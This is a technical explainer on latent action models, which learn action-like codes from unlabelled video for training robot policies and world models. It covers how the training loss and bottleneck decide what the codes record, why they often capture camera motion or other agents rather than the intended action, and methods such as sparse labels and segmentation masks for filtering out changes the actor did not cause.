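# What latent action codes record: visible change, not intended effect

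## How a code is made from two frames

A latent action model is a neural network that learns from video alone to summarise, in a short list of numbers, what changed between one frame and a later one. Researchers call this list a latent action, or a code. The training videos have no labels for what the person or robot on screen was doing. Roboticists nevertheless use the codes as if they were actions to train policies, which take the current camera image and output the robot's next movement, and world models, which predict what the camera will show after a given action.

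Latent action codes are attractive because they can be made from video alone, which is plentiful. To teach a robot by imitation, engineers normally need recordings that pair every image with the command the robot received at that moment. They mostly get these by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot. *Latent Action Pretraining Through World Modeling* (Tharwat, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes such labels as expensive to collect, hard to scale and prone to bias. Video of people going about their day is much easier to get. *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses 44,711 hours of egocentric video, filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, for a robot world model. The longest robot dataset in its comparison has about 2,900 hours. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) recounts how NVIDIA's robotics team pictures the supply of training data as a pyramid, with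 web and human video at the base, simulated data in the middle and a small tip of real robot recordings.

A video frame, though, is a grid of colour values. It contains no motor commands, no measurement of how hard a hand pressed, and no statement of what the person wanted. Software can estimate hand poses from the picture and so recover part of the movement, but Gao and colleagues decided against this, because such software has trouble with hidden hands and moving cameras and leaves out arm movement and walking. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LAPT-Scale*, tried both routes on a real robot. With 5,000 hours of human video labelled by hand pose, the robot succeeded in 55% of trials, exactly its rate with no human video at all. With codes as the labels it reached 85%. (That is three tasks with 20 trials each, so the figures are rough.)

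Suppose that in an egocentric clip, a person wearing a head camera pushes a kitchen drawer shut. A cup on the counter rattles, and a glass that never appears in the picture falls behind the cabinet.

### One training step

Call a frame from just before the push *o*, and a frame from a moment later *o′*. The model has two parts. The encoder, also known as the inverse dynamics model, takes both frames and outputs the code *z*. The decoder, or forward dynamics model, takes only the earlier frame and the code, and outputs a guess at the later frame, written *ô′*. In the notation of Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, training looks for the encoder and decoder that minimise

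$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\hat{o}' - o'\|_2^2\right], \qquad z = \psi_{\text{IDM}}(o, o'), \quad \hat{o}' = \psi_{\text{FDM}}(o, z).$$

The error is the squared difference between each value in the guess and the matching value in the real later frame, summed over all the values and averaged over all the frame pairs in the dataset. Training adjusts both networks slightly in the direction that reduces this error, then repeats with new pairs.

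In the drawer clip, the decoder can fill in the wall tiles and most of the worktop from *o*, since they look the same a moment later, but it can't infer from *o* alone how far the drawer has moved. That information has to come through *z*, so training pushes the encoder to put it there. Nobody decides in advance what each number in *z* represents.

The gap between the frames varies across designs. *Flowing With Purpose* (2026) uses frames one second apart so that the codes pick up coarse movements, while Gao and colleagues vary the gap at random. In *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026), the code is the compressed later view minus the compressed earlier one. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) predict the output of a pretrained vision network instead of raw pixels, and measure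 the error with absolute differences instead of squared ones.

### The bottleneck

The scheme described so far has a trivial solution. The encoder could copy all of *o′* into *z*, and the decoder could output that copy with zero error. Milder versions, in which the code carries some of the later frame's content for the decoder to copy, are called future leakage.

Every design therefore limits how much *z* can carry. The simplest way is to make the code small. Gao and colleagues allow 32 numbers per code, while each frame their encoder takes in has 230,400 colour values. Many models also add noise. The encoder outputs a centre and a spread, the code is drawn at random from that range, and a penalty keeps the range close to a standard bell curve, so the noise hides very fine distinctions. A sparsity penalty pushes most of the numbers in a code towards zero. *CLAW* (2026) rescales each code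 to length one, so only its direction can vary. The remaining common choice is a codebook, a fixed list of allowed codes, and the model replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry.

The best limit depends on the footage. Garrido and colleagues compared sparsity, noise and a codebook on YouTube video. They could tune the sparse and noisy codes across a wide range of accuracy. The codebook version stayed close in accuracy to a model with no code and could not properly reproduce a man walking into the room. Xiang and colleagues also got blurry frames and misplaced hands from a codebook. But Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act Without Actions*, found that the codebook was important to their method's success in simple video games, where the player has a few buttons.

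A bottleneck limits how much information the code can hold, and the loss determines which information is kept. Neither tests for relevance to control, so the common claim that the bottleneck makes the code about control seems too generous. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026), for instance, credits the bottleneck with encouraging the code to capture "control-relevant changes". *Flowing With Purpose* more carefully grants that codes in practice capture all the visual dynamics of a scene, including camera motion and background. It adds that this does little harm in robot footage, where almost nothing moves except the robot.

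### Why anyone expected an action

The reason for calling these codes actions comes from Schmidt and Jiang, whose method is known as LAPO (Latent Action Policies). They argue roughly that the decoder already has the earlier frame, so the code only needs to describe the difference. In a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same situation always leads to the same result, the action fully determines that difference. Naming the action is also a very short way to describe it. If a game character moves left, and the scenery, the score and a falling rock all change as a result, "the player pressed left" accounts for every change. So a model under heavy pressure to compress may learn codes that match the buttons, though it has never had any information about buttons.

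Schmidt and Jiang offered this as a hypothesis that holds "at least in deterministic environments", and tested it on 16 games from the Procgen benchmark. Their set-up used about 8 million frames of expert play. In games such as Miner and Maze, the codes formed neat clusters that matched the true actions. In CoinRun, Jumper and several others, the clusters were more fragmented. Most of these games show only the character's surroundings, so each step brings new scenery into view, and Schmidt and Jiang suspect that the encoder had to pass that scenery along as well. The codes therefore seem to have held more than the button press, even in games with simple controls and graphics.

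A kitchen meets the condition much less well. The same push can end differently depending on what is in the drawer and how the runners slide, and none of that is in the frame. Other things move too. Zhang and colleagues write the later frame as a sum,

$$o' = o + q + \epsilon,$$

where *q* is the controllable change, the part the actor's action caused, and *ε* is the exogenous change, which covers everything else (a passer-by, a flickering lamp, and in their treatment camera shake). In the simplified linear model that they analyse, the code keeps whichever changes vary most, from either source.

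Schmidt and Jiang also describe a limit that applies even without randomness. If an action's effect appears on screen after a delay, the model assigns the action to the moment the effect appears. They write that a policy trained on the codes "models the visible effects of an action, not the action itself".

### From codes to motor commands

The encoder needs the later frame, so a robot cannot use it to decide what to do next. LAPO set the three-stage pattern that most later work follows. After training the encoder and decoder, the researchers run the encoder over the whole video collection to label every frame pair with a code *z*. They then train a policy π to predict the code from the present frame *o* alone, by minimising ‖π(*o*) − *z*‖². Finally, they use a small set of recordings with known actions to learn a mapping from codes to real controls.

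That last step can need very little labelled data. In Procgen, fewer than 256 labelled transitions were enough to match a policy that had learned from scratch over 4 million steps of play. Adding more labels eventually stopped helping, probably because one code can stand for different actions in different situations, and the translator was given only the code. When the policy could also practise in the game and collect rewards, it recovered the expert's performance within 4 million frames, while a policy learning from scratch reached 44% of it.

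The saving is smaller with robots. *ELA* (Hsu and Stone, 2026) trains the encoder, the policy and the translator jointly, so that the codes stay easy to predict and translate. On ten simulated tabletop tasks, with action labels for only 5 of 50 demonstrations per task, this method raised a standard imitation policy's success rate from 31% to 54%. Tharwat and colleagues drop the encoder. Their policy generates codes from the current image and a written instruction, a world model predicts the next frames from those codes, and the policy then trains on real robot actions. Success on five physical tasks rose from 84% to 94%.

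*One Prior, Two Dynamics* (2026) sorts current uses by whether a model takes codes as input, as a world model does, or outputs them, as a policy or planner does. Among the policies, NVIDIA's humanoid model in *GR00T N1* (2025) learns from human video by treating the codes as commands for another type of robot body. Xiang and colleagues trained their encoder on 23,300 hours of egocentric video, labelled a cleaner 5,100 hours with codes for the policy, and followed up with 250 hours of real robot data. *GeoLAM* (2026) trains its encoder only on human video and then freezes it so later robot training cannot change the codes.

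World models use the codes in place of real commands. Gao and colleagues pretrain a world model with codes, then reset the layer that receives them and retrain the model on a robot's true commands. Pretraining with codes modestly improved image quality on a test with unfamiliar objects and actions. PSNR, a standard measure in decibels (higher is better), was 19.9 after pretraining on the same videos without codes, 20.3 with codes, and 20.5 with hand poses that a headset measured during filming. Garrido and colleagues leave the world model unchanged and train a small controller to convert known robot actions into codes. This lets them plan arm movements with a model that has learned only from internet video.

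All these systems use real action labels at some point. Their results therefore show that codes are a useful head start, but not that a code is an action before the labels are introduced. Xiang and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that the codes line up with the movements a robot can control independently.

### What the loss has no term for

We can distinguish four things in the drawer clip that everyday speech treats as one. The action is the signals to the person's muscles and the push they produced. The visible change is the difference between the two frames. The intended effect is the outcome the person wanted, whether or not it happened. A side effect is a consequence of the action that the person was not aiming for, whether or not the camera recorded it. Suppose the person also wanted to close the drawer quietly because someone is asleep next door.

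| In the kitchen | Group | Trace in the later frame |
|---|---|---|
| The drawer slides shut | Seen and intended | Large |
| The cup rattles | Seen and not intended | Small: a shifted or blurred edge |
| The hand presses, the runners resist | Physical but unseen | Indirect, through how far the drawer has moved |
| The glass falls behind the cabinet | Physical but unseen | None |
| The drawer closes without a noise | Meant but not achieved | None |

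The person's push caused the cup to rattle, so the rattling belongs to the controllable change, along with the drawer's movement. A filter that perfectly removed passers-by and flickering lamps would still leave the rattling in the code. The sum *q* + *ε* separates changes the actor caused from other changes, regardless of whether the actor intended them.

The loss does not distinguish between different intentions or physical causes behind the same frames. It compares *ô′* with *o′* and uses no data except the frames, so it depends on the dataset only through how often each pair (*o*, *o′*) occurs. Suppose a kitchen drawer closes in two datasets with identical frame pairs, occurring equally often. The person may have wanted silence in one and been slamming the drawer in anger in the other, or a hand may have pushed it fully shut in one while a soft-close spring pulled it in for the last few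 centimetres in the other. Every possible encoder and decoder still scores exactly the same on both datasets, so training does not favour a code that tells them apart.

Codes can still hold information about force and aim. A harder push usually moves the drawer further between the two frames, and people who push drawers mostly want them shut, so a code that records how far the drawer moved will correlate with both. But the correlation comes from the habits of the people in the footage, and it can fail when people act differently.

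According to Zhang and colleagues, users want a code to be as informative as possible about the true action and as uninformative as possible about exogenous change and the earlier frame. The loss, however, does not include the true action, and more elaborate losses do not automatically fix this. Xiang and colleagues add terms for perceptual similarity, object structure and optical flow (the apparent motion of each patch of the image). These terms help the robot considerably, but each one still compares a predicted frame with a real one.

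Hsu and Stone's joint training is a true exception, because its loss includes a term for error on the robot's recorded commands. That term applies only to the labelled robot demonstrations, and it adds information about commands, not purpose. Gao and colleagues had crude information about purpose, because every clip in their largest dataset came with a sentence describing the task. But their encoder takes only the frames, and they pretrained the world model with an empty text prompt.

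## Why the code keeps the largest visible changes, whoever caused them

If a latent action model leaves a change out of the code, the decoder gets that part of the later frame wrong. A tight bottleneck can't hold every change, so training drops the ones whose omission adds least to the error. Those are mostly the small changes, and the loss doesn't depend on who or what caused them. Zhang and colleagues proved an exact version of this for a simplified model whose encoder and decoder are both linear, meaning they only multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add the results.

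### From prediction error to principal components

Write each frame as a column of $d_o$ numbers and the code as a much shorter column of $d_z$ numbers. The linear encoder and decoder are

$$z = Co + Do', \qquad \hat{o}' = Ao + Bz,$$

where *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* are tables of weights that training adjusts. The later frame is *o′* = *o* + *q* + *ε*, as before, with *q* the controllable change and *ε* the exogenous change. Substituting this and collecting terms gives the decoder's error:

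$$o' - \hat{o}' = (I - A - BC - BD)\,o + (I - BD)(q + \epsilon).$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. The first term involves only the earlier frame. The decoder sees that frame directly, through *A* and without any bottleneck, so training can choose *A* to cancel the whole term. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the changes are uncorrelated with the earlier frame, so no cross term survives the squaring. (Footage of skilled people breaks this assumption, because what they do depends on what they see.) What remains is

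$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|(I - BD)(q + \epsilon)\|_2^2\right].$$

The two kinds of change now appear only as a sum. *D* compresses that sum to $d_z$ numbers, *B* expands it again, and the loss measures how far the result is from the original sum. Finding the *B* and *D* that minimize this loss is a statistical problem called principal component analysis (PCA).

PCA treats each frame pair as a point, placed according to how much each colour value changed. Many pairs form a cloud, which is usually stretched because colour values change together. For example, when a drawer slides, a whole block of the image brightens or darkens together. PCA finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, then the longest direction at right angles to that one, and so on. The variance along each direction is that direction's share of the total change. The best code with $d_z$ numbers records where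 a point lies along the first $d_z$ directions and drops the others. Its remaining loss is the sum of the variances along the dropped directions.

### A hand and a swaying camera

Suppose only two things change in the kitchen footage. The person's hand moves, with variance 1, and the head camera sways, with variance 4. The two movements are independent and change the image along perpendicular directions.

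A code with one number has a loss of 1 if it records the sway, because the decoder misses the hand, and a loss of 4 if it records the hand. If it records a blend, along a direction at angle θ to the sway, the loss is 1 + 3 sin²θ, which is lowest when θ is zero. The best code therefore records the sway and nothing about the hand. This would be true even if the sway's variance were 1.01 and the hand's were 1.

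If the code has two numbers, it can record both changes, and the loss falls to zero. But the code still doesn't identify which change is the action. The first number could be the sway and the second the hand's movement, or the first could be their sum and the second their difference. The decoder can undo any such mixing, so all these codes have zero loss. Recovering the hand's movement requires extra information, such as a few recordings with known actions.

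This matters for how people judge codes. *Reconstructing Is Not Acting* (2026) measures how many independent directions a set of codes spans and treats a broad spread as a sign of diverse actions. In the kitchen, the sway would broaden the spread just as the hand does. The paper also uses linear probes, which are linear models trained on the finished codes to predict a known quantity such as the true action.

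Probes can also mislead when the two changes are correlated. People tend to turn their heads towards whatever they are reaching for. If the variances stay the same but hand and sway have a correlation of 0.5, the best one-number code is a blend of about 0.96 parts sway to 0.29 parts hand. A linear probe would recover 36% of the variance in the hand's motion from this code, and nearly 99% of the variance in the sway. The 36% would look like partial success at recording the action, but a code of pure sway would already give 25%.

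### What the simulations found

Zhang and colleagues checked the theory on artificial data. Each "frame" was 128 random numbers, and each action was 8 random numbers that altered the frame through a fixed random matrix. They trained the linear model for 4,000 steps and then fitted linear readouts to measure how well the code predicted the controllable change, the exogenous change and the earlier frame.

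When there was no exogenous change, a code of 8 or more numbers captured the action completely, even though the model had no action labels. This supports Schmidt and Jiang's original hypothesis, at least for linear models. A shorter code kept only the strongest parts of the action's effect.

Next they added independent noise to every number in the frame, as a camera sensor might. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 1 for the action's effect, and did almost no harm. Sensor noise adds the same variance in every direction, so it doesn't change which directions vary most. A code that keeps 8 of 128 directions also discards about 94% of the noise, because that share lies in the other 120.

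Other agents differ because their movements, like the action, are concentrated in a few directions. Zhang and colleagues simulated a second agent with 8-number actions of its own. When the second agent's effect had a standard deviation of 0.5, the code recorded the controllable change first, and 8 numbers was still the best size. At a standard deviation of 2.0, the effect had four times the action's variance (the same ratio as for the sway and the hand), and the code recorded the other agent's movements first. A longer code eventually recorded the action too, but no length excluded the other agent's movements.

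The loss also doesn't penalize a code for including some of the earlier frame, because the decoder already has that frame and can subtract it from the code. The same push could therefore get a different code in a different kitchen. To get around this, Zhang and colleagues had to measure a cleaned-up version of the code in these simulations.

Deep models also encode visible changes regardless of what caused them. *CLAW* reports that in Crafter, a survival game, the picture can change appreciably on steps where the player issues no command. In *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos*, Ye, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on videos of people handling objects. The camera moved in these videos, and some of the codes the model learned stood for camera movements: slightly down, to the right, slightly up. They present this as a possible advantage for navigation, and it may be, but a code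 for downward camera movement doesn't correspond to a command for a robot arm on a fixed base.

### What counts as large

A change is large in this sense if it contributes a lot of squared error over the whole dataset. So its rank depends on how much of the image it covers, how strongly it alters each colour value, and how often it happens, not on how important it is to the task.

*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) splits the size of exogenous change into two factors: how often the exogenous part of the scene changes between frames, and how far such a change moves the representation that the model has to predict. A flickering lamp changes many pixel values, but a pretrained vision network's representation may barely change, in which case the flicker ranks lower.

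Choosing a better representation does not always separate the action from other visible changes. *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (2026) tested simulated robots with a distractor video playing over most of the frame. In these tests, changes in the features of V-JEPA 2, a strong pretrained video network, carried no linear information about the action. When the researchers made an existing method align its codes with those feature changes, a score for retrieving the right body pose fell from 40% to 37%.

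Controllable changes also compete with one another for space in the code. A robot arm's movement might alter 10% of the image in every frame pair, while the closing of its gripper alters 1% of the image in one pair out of fifty. If the affected values change equally strongly, the arm's movement contributes 500 times as much squared error. A tight code would therefore drop the gripper's closing first, even though the robot causes both changes and the task fails without the grasp.

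### Does this explain poor grasping?

Ye and colleagues' method, LAPA, trains its codes on squared pixel error through a small codebook. Each code is a sequence of four entries, each chosen from a list of eight, giving 4,096 possible codes. The policy is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers replace its output layer before fine-tuning it on labelled robot recordings.

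LAPA and OpenVLA are models of similar size that learned from the same 970,000 robot demonstrations, but only OpenVLA was given the true actions. After fine-tuning on 150 labelled recordings per task, LAPA averaged 50.1% across three tabletop tasks and OpenVLA 43.9%, with partial credit for partial success. LAPA was better at reaching the object, at 83.33% against 66.67%, but did worse at picking up an object and putting it in a sink. Most of its failures came from grasping too early.

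The ranking by size predicts good reaching and bad grasping, but this pattern has other possible causes. Ye and colleagues note that each labelled recording contains only one or two grasps, so 150 recordings may not be enough to teach the model when to close the gripper on objects of different shapes. *From Video to Control* (2026), a survey, notes that replacing the output layer can create a mismatch between what the model learned to predict and the commands it now has to produce. OpenVLA also had a large advantage in grasping because it was trained on the true gripper commands in the demonstrations, about 911,000 of which involved picking and placing by Ye and colleagues' keyword count.

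Another result in the same paper points the other way. When the researchers pretrained on a smaller robot dataset, Bridge V2, LAPA beat the models trained with true actions at pick-and-place. They suspect that those models had overfitted to the commands of the robot in that dataset, which was different from the robot in the test. With 18 trials per task, none of these comparisons is very precise. LAPA's grasping is weak evidence for the ranking at best, though Ye and colleagues suggest that a larger set of codes might help, which would be a natural fix to try if the codes were leaving out small motions.

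Later work hasn't settled this. Lee and colleagues retrained LAPA's encoder and decoder from scratch on Bridge V2 and used a linear probe to read the robot's commands from the codes. For the arm's change of position, the probe's error was 0.419, where 1 means no better than always guessing the average. For wrist rotation and the gripper, it did no better than guessing. The gripper result fits the theory's prediction, but the probe also failed on both for every other variant they trained, including one that used true actions as an extra training target, and they link these failures to the small scale of the experiment.

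*EgoLAM* (2026) argues that a model trained to predict the next frame of head-camera video can omit the hand's motion, because accurate reconstruction provides no separate signal to preserve it. It adds that even a model that predicts objects instead of pixels can encode a turn of the head as an action. These are the paper's reasons for its design, so they are better evidence of what its researchers think goes wrong than of how often it happens.

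However, *DreamX* (2026), which learns codes with a video diffusion model, shows that small motions can survive. Its codes reproduced a grasp and lift. Perturbing them disrupted the manipulation but left the surrounding scene mostly unchanged, and the encoder's attention fell on hands and grippers. *ReLAP* (2026) credits continuous codes, rather than codebooks, with capturing fine-grained motion. If that is right, a fair part of the trouble with grasping may come from LAPA's 4,096 codes and not from latent action models in general. *DreamX*'s evidence is a set of example clips, though, and a visible grasp in a reconstructed clip doesn't show whether a robot could time one from the code.

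### Why some of the later scene gets into the code

Exogenous change takes up room in the code that the action needs. Lee and colleagues ask whether a code could be free of exogenous content altogether. In their linear model, this is impossible under one condition.

They divide the state of the world into a part the actor controls, *s*, and an exogenous part, *ξ*. Both determine what the camera records. Suppose someone walks through the kitchen behind the drawer, and let *ξ′* be that person's position in the later frame. The decoder isn't given the later frame, so it can get information about *ξ′* only from the code.

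Suppose that some best solution had a code with no trace of *ξ′*. The code affects the prediction only through *Bz*, so it can change the prediction only along certain directions in the image. The real later frame varies with *ξ′* along those directions, but the prediction can't, so some error remains. With the same decoder, a new encoder could supply exactly what the prediction is missing in those directions. This would reduce the error there to zero and leave the error everywhere else unchanged. The new model would have a lower total error, so the original solution could not have been the best.

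The theorem requires exogenous variation to reach every direction in the space of frames. Zhang and colleagues' simulation of a weak second agent doesn't contradict it, because that agent's effect covered only 8 of the 128 directions, so the code could mostly exclude it. Real video probably meets the condition, since every pixel has some sensor noise. But the theorem then guarantees only that something leaks, which might be a faint trace of that noise. Experiments are needed to measure how much leaks in practice.

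In a simulation with the linear model, Lee and colleagues varied how often the exogenous state switched between the two frames. With more frequent switching, the codes varied more with the exogenous state and a probe recovered the action less well. They then tested LAPA using versions of the Bridge V2 recordings in which a simulated robot of another type replaces the original and makes the same movements. The robot's appearance serves as the exogenous state.

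The encoder received an earlier frame with the original robot and a later frame with the replacement. The decoder received the code and the same earlier frame, and it drew a robot that looked like the replacement. If the code had described only the movement, the decoder would have drawn the original robot in its new position.

Lee and colleagues measured this in PSNR (higher is better). Compared with the true later frame, the prediction was 7.3 dB worse than an ordinary reconstruction, or roughly five times the squared error. Compared with the frame showing the replacement robot, it was only 1.9 dB worse than an ordinary reconstruction of that robot's recording, or about one and a half times the squared error. Part of that drop may come from the artificial frames, since LAPA's ordinary reconstructions are 1.4 dB worse for the altered recordings. Together, these figures put the prediction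 about 4 dB closer to the replacement robot's frame than to the true one.

When they retrained the model from scratch on Bridge V2, the output was still closer to the swapped frame, but the gap was much smaller. It averaged 0.69 dB over five training runs, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 1.23. The size of the effect therefore depended heavily on the model.

If the decoder has learned what a few kinds of robot arm look like, one of 4,096 codes is enough to indicate which kind to draw, even though it can't hold a picture. Choosing among a few kinds takes very little information. This is probably how the code carries a robot's appearance, although Lee and colleagues didn't test it.

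### The scene-cut test

Garrido and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. Their model predicts the features of a frozen V-JEPA 2 vision network, and each code has 128 numbers. They trained the encoder and decoder together on 16-frame YouTube clips at four frames per second. The decoder receives all the frames so far.

For their test, they stitched the beginning of one video to the end of another, creating an abrupt cut. Movement can't explain the frame after the cut, so a model could predict it only if the encoder had packed the new scene into the code. If that happened, the error at the cut would be as low as anywhere else. They measured the error with LPIPS, which approximates how different two images look to a person (lower means more similar).

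| Limit on the code | Capacity | Error without a cut | Error at a cut | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Low | 0.28 | 0.66 | 2.3 times |
| Sparsity | High | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.4 times |
| Added noise | Low | 0.33 | 0.69 | 2.1 times |
| Added noise | High | 0.21 | 0.54 | 2.5 times |
| Codebook | Low | 0.34 | 0.69 | 2.0 times |
| Codebook | High | 0.29 | 0.68 | 2.3 times |

The error at least doubled for every model. Garrido and colleagues conclude that none of the models can simply encode the next frame, and they suggest that the variety of the footage makes this hard to learn.

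Larger codes do carry more of the new scene after a cut, though the ratios don't show it. As capacity rises, the error at a cut falls from 0.66 to 0.50 with sparse codes and from 0.69 to 0.54 with noisy codes. The ratios stay high only because the error on normal clips falls too. The sample images also show more of the scene at higher capacity, although their quality is extremely poor. Garrido and colleagues call the leaked information minor and attribute it to having to encode objects that enter and leave the picture. Even in the uncut clip of the man walking into the room, the sparse and noisy codes missed the exact colour of his shirt.

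Both results can be right because they answer different questions. Lee and colleagues tested whether any exogenous content gets into the code and found that a robot's appearance did, while Garrido and colleagues found that the code couldn't hold a whole new frame. A code can easily contain "a person has appeared on the left" or "the arm is now the black one" without containing the whole frame. The models also differ in almost every respect, including the footage, the bottleneck and the choice of pixels or features, so a direct comparison would need both tests on the same model.

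The two tests also share a weakness. Each gives the encoder a pair of frames that would never occur in a normal clip, and the only way to encode the change between them is to describe the new content. Garrido and colleagues note that a model that encodes the next frame at the cuts they made might not do so under normal conditions. The same caution applies to the swap test, where one robot turns into another halfway through a movement. That test shows that LAPA's code *can* carry appearance, but it is weaker evidence of how much of the code appearance takes up in ordinary footage.

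### From the linear model to deep networks

Zhang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both acknowledge that their linear models differ from those used in practice. Those encoders and decoders are deep networks, and many use codebooks. Changes in video also aren't always additive. For example, when a hand moves in front of a cup, the cup's pixels disappear. The ranking by variance is therefore only a rule of thumb outside the linear case, where it has been proved.

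A deep decoder can predict many changes without the code. If it sees several past frames, as in Garrido and colleagues' model, it can guess where a rolling ball will be next, so the code doesn't need to include the ball, however much of the image it covers. In the linear version of this in Lee and colleagues' more general derivation, the decoder handles everything it can predict from the earlier frame, and only the remaining changes compete for a place in the code. The relevant size is therefore that of the unpredicted change.

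Second, some large changes take little information to describe. When a camera turns slightly, thousands of colour values change, and they change differently in every room. A linear model would need many directions to cover those changes, but a deep decoder that already has the earlier frame could probably use just two numbers, one for how far the view moved sideways and one for how far it moved up or down. This leaves more of the code for the hand's motion than the linear theory suggests. Camera motion would still tend to be among the first changes the code records, because those two numbers remove error all over the frame.

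Lee and colleagues tested the basic prediction in a small nonlinear model with a codebook. In a grid of four rows, a square moved through the top three while the pixels in the bottom row flickered at random. The brighter the flicker, the more of it the code recorded. But this is an easy case for the theory, because the square followed a fixed path. The decoder could predict the square's next move from its current position, so the code had little to record besides the flicker.

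Real video also provides a counterexample to "largest first". *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026) compares several latent action models on a clip of a robot carrying a banana to a basket. With four existing models, the arm and the banana blurred or vanished when they moved fastest and the change between frames was large. The paper's own model kept them sharp, which the researchers attribute to the pretrained video model it builds on. This is only one clip, chosen by people with a competing method, but it fits the view that the decoder's abilities matter as well as the size of the change. Encoding a change does little to reduce the error if the decoder can't draw it from a short code, even if the change fills much of the frame.

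## Methods for removing changes the actor did not cause

Reconstruction error alone cannot separate the changes the actor caused from all the others, so every method for filtering out exogenous change also relies on a few true actions, the output of another vision model, a second camera, or a person's decision about which footage to use. These additions often help, sometimes a lot. But only true actions select changes by cause. The others select by a property that usually accompanies the cause, such as being on the robot's body or being visible from two sides. In the drawer clip, that property does not always match the cause.

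### A few true actions

In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested Schmidt and Jiang's method, LAPO, on simulated bodies that run, hop or walk while a video plays behind them, the camera shakes and the bodies change colour. They used 5,000 recordings for each of four tasks. LAPO's policies did worse than a policy that imitated only the few labelled recordings.

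Nikulin and colleagues first tried to remove these changes without labels. Their model, LAOM, lets the encoder compare frames up to ten steps apart, which doubled the quality of the codes as measured by a linear probe. Enlarging the code from 128 numbers to 8,192 improved it another 2.5 times. They also had the model predict compact features instead of pixels, and they randomly shifted and rotated the training images. Overall, probe quality rose eightfold, but the policies' scores at most doubled and were only slightly better than those from imitating the labelled recordings. They think the policies improved less because the larger code contains nearly everything in the scene along with the action, and the policy has to learn to predict all of it.

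They then used the labels in training the codes. For the labelled recordings, a linear layer predicted the true action from the code, and its error counted towards the loss. Only about 2.5% of the data had labels, which the last stage needs anyway to translate codes into controls. Supervision raised scores by a factor of 4.2 on average, to 0.44, where 1 is the score of a policy trained on a fully labelled dataset. It also made smaller codes workable. Shrinking the code to 64 numbers lowered performance by 16% with labels and by 63% without. Zhang and colleagues had also found that predicting actions helped in their linear simulations, with labels for 1% of the data.

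Results are weaker when the labels come from a different body. When LAOM was trained on three of the bodies with labels from the fourth, supervision still helped, but the result was no better than imitating those labels from scratch. Training a robot from human video is closer to this case than to having labels from the same body. The settings were also chosen by checking against true actions for the full dataset, so the reported results are closer to an upper limit than to what a user could expect.

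Lee and colleagues have an explanation for why labels help, at least in their linear model. Take any target *y* that hardly depends on the exogenous state. If the same movement happens twice, once with a passer-by and once without, the two targets *y* and *ỹ* differ by at most *η* in squared distance. Let *z* and *z̃* be the two codes, let *W* be a matrix that predicts the target from the code, and let *L* be its mean squared error. Then

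$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|W(z-\tilde z)\|^2\right] \le 6L + 3\eta.$$

The bound follows because *W*(*z* − *z̃*) is a combination of three vectors: the prediction errors for the two recordings and the difference between their targets. The squared length of a sum of three vectors is at most three times the sum of their squared lengths. The squared prediction errors each average *L* and the squared difference between the targets is at most *η*, so the squared length of *W*(*z* − *z̃*) averages at most 6*L* + 3*η*.

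So if *W* predicts a stable target well, the part of the code that *W* uses can't change much when a passer-by walks through. The bound covers the whole code only if *W* uses every direction in it, which requires *y* to have at least as many numbers as *z*. A robot arm's action usually has seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Codes are usually longer. *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (Bu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) got the best average results on three simulated benchmarks with 32 numbers. A seven-number target leaves at least 25 directions of such a code unconstrained. The model can still lower the reconstruction error, which remains part of the loss, by encoding exogenous changes in those directions.

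### Restricting the loss to the actor's pixels

Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, keep LAPO's overall design and remove the background from the loss instead. A pretrained segmentation network called SAM 2.1 receives a box around the actor in the first frame and marks the actor's pixels in the whole video. If *M′* is 1 on those pixels of the later frame and 0 elsewhere, the new loss is

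$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\|M'\|_1}\,\|M' \odot (\hat{o}' - o')\|_2^2,$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and the fraction divides by the number of marked pixels. Errors on background pixels now count for nothing, so a code that describes the background video no longer reduces the loss. The encoder still sees the full frames.

The tests used the same four moving bodies and ten simulated robot arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, all with videos playing in the background. Scores are fractions of an expert's score, and a probe error of 1 means the probe does no better than guessing the average action.

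| Added to LAPO | Probe error, moving bodies | Score, moving bodies | Probe error, robot arm | Score, robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Optical flow | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Masks from SAM 2.1 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Perfect masks from the simulator | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| True action labels (LAOM) | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

Masks clearly work here, and they need no action labels while the codes are being learned. The largest gains that Fechner and colleagues report (4.97 times the score and 3.51 times less probe error) come from the simulator's perfect masks, but SAM's masks do almost as well, with 4.7 and 3.4. The method also tolerates imprecise masks. When the researchers grew or shrank them by up to three pixels, the probe error on the robot-arm tasks stayed below that of every other method without labels. With a still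 background, though, masks made almost no difference for the robot arm (0.83, against 0.85 for plain LAPO).

On the moving bodies, perfect masks gave a slightly lower probe error than labels did, but the policies trained using masks scored a third lower, so a probe can misrank methods. Fechner and colleagues suspect that codes trained with labels hold up better when a policy drifts into situations that the recordings don't cover. In Bu and colleagues' comparison of 41 design choices, probe results tracked robot success less consistently than a measure of how well the decoder predicted the next frame.

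The method assumes that the pixels inside the mask depend mainly on the actor's state. Head-camera video often violates this assumption, because turning the head moves the hand across the image. The mask follows the hand, so the camera's motion still affects the loss through the hand's pixels.

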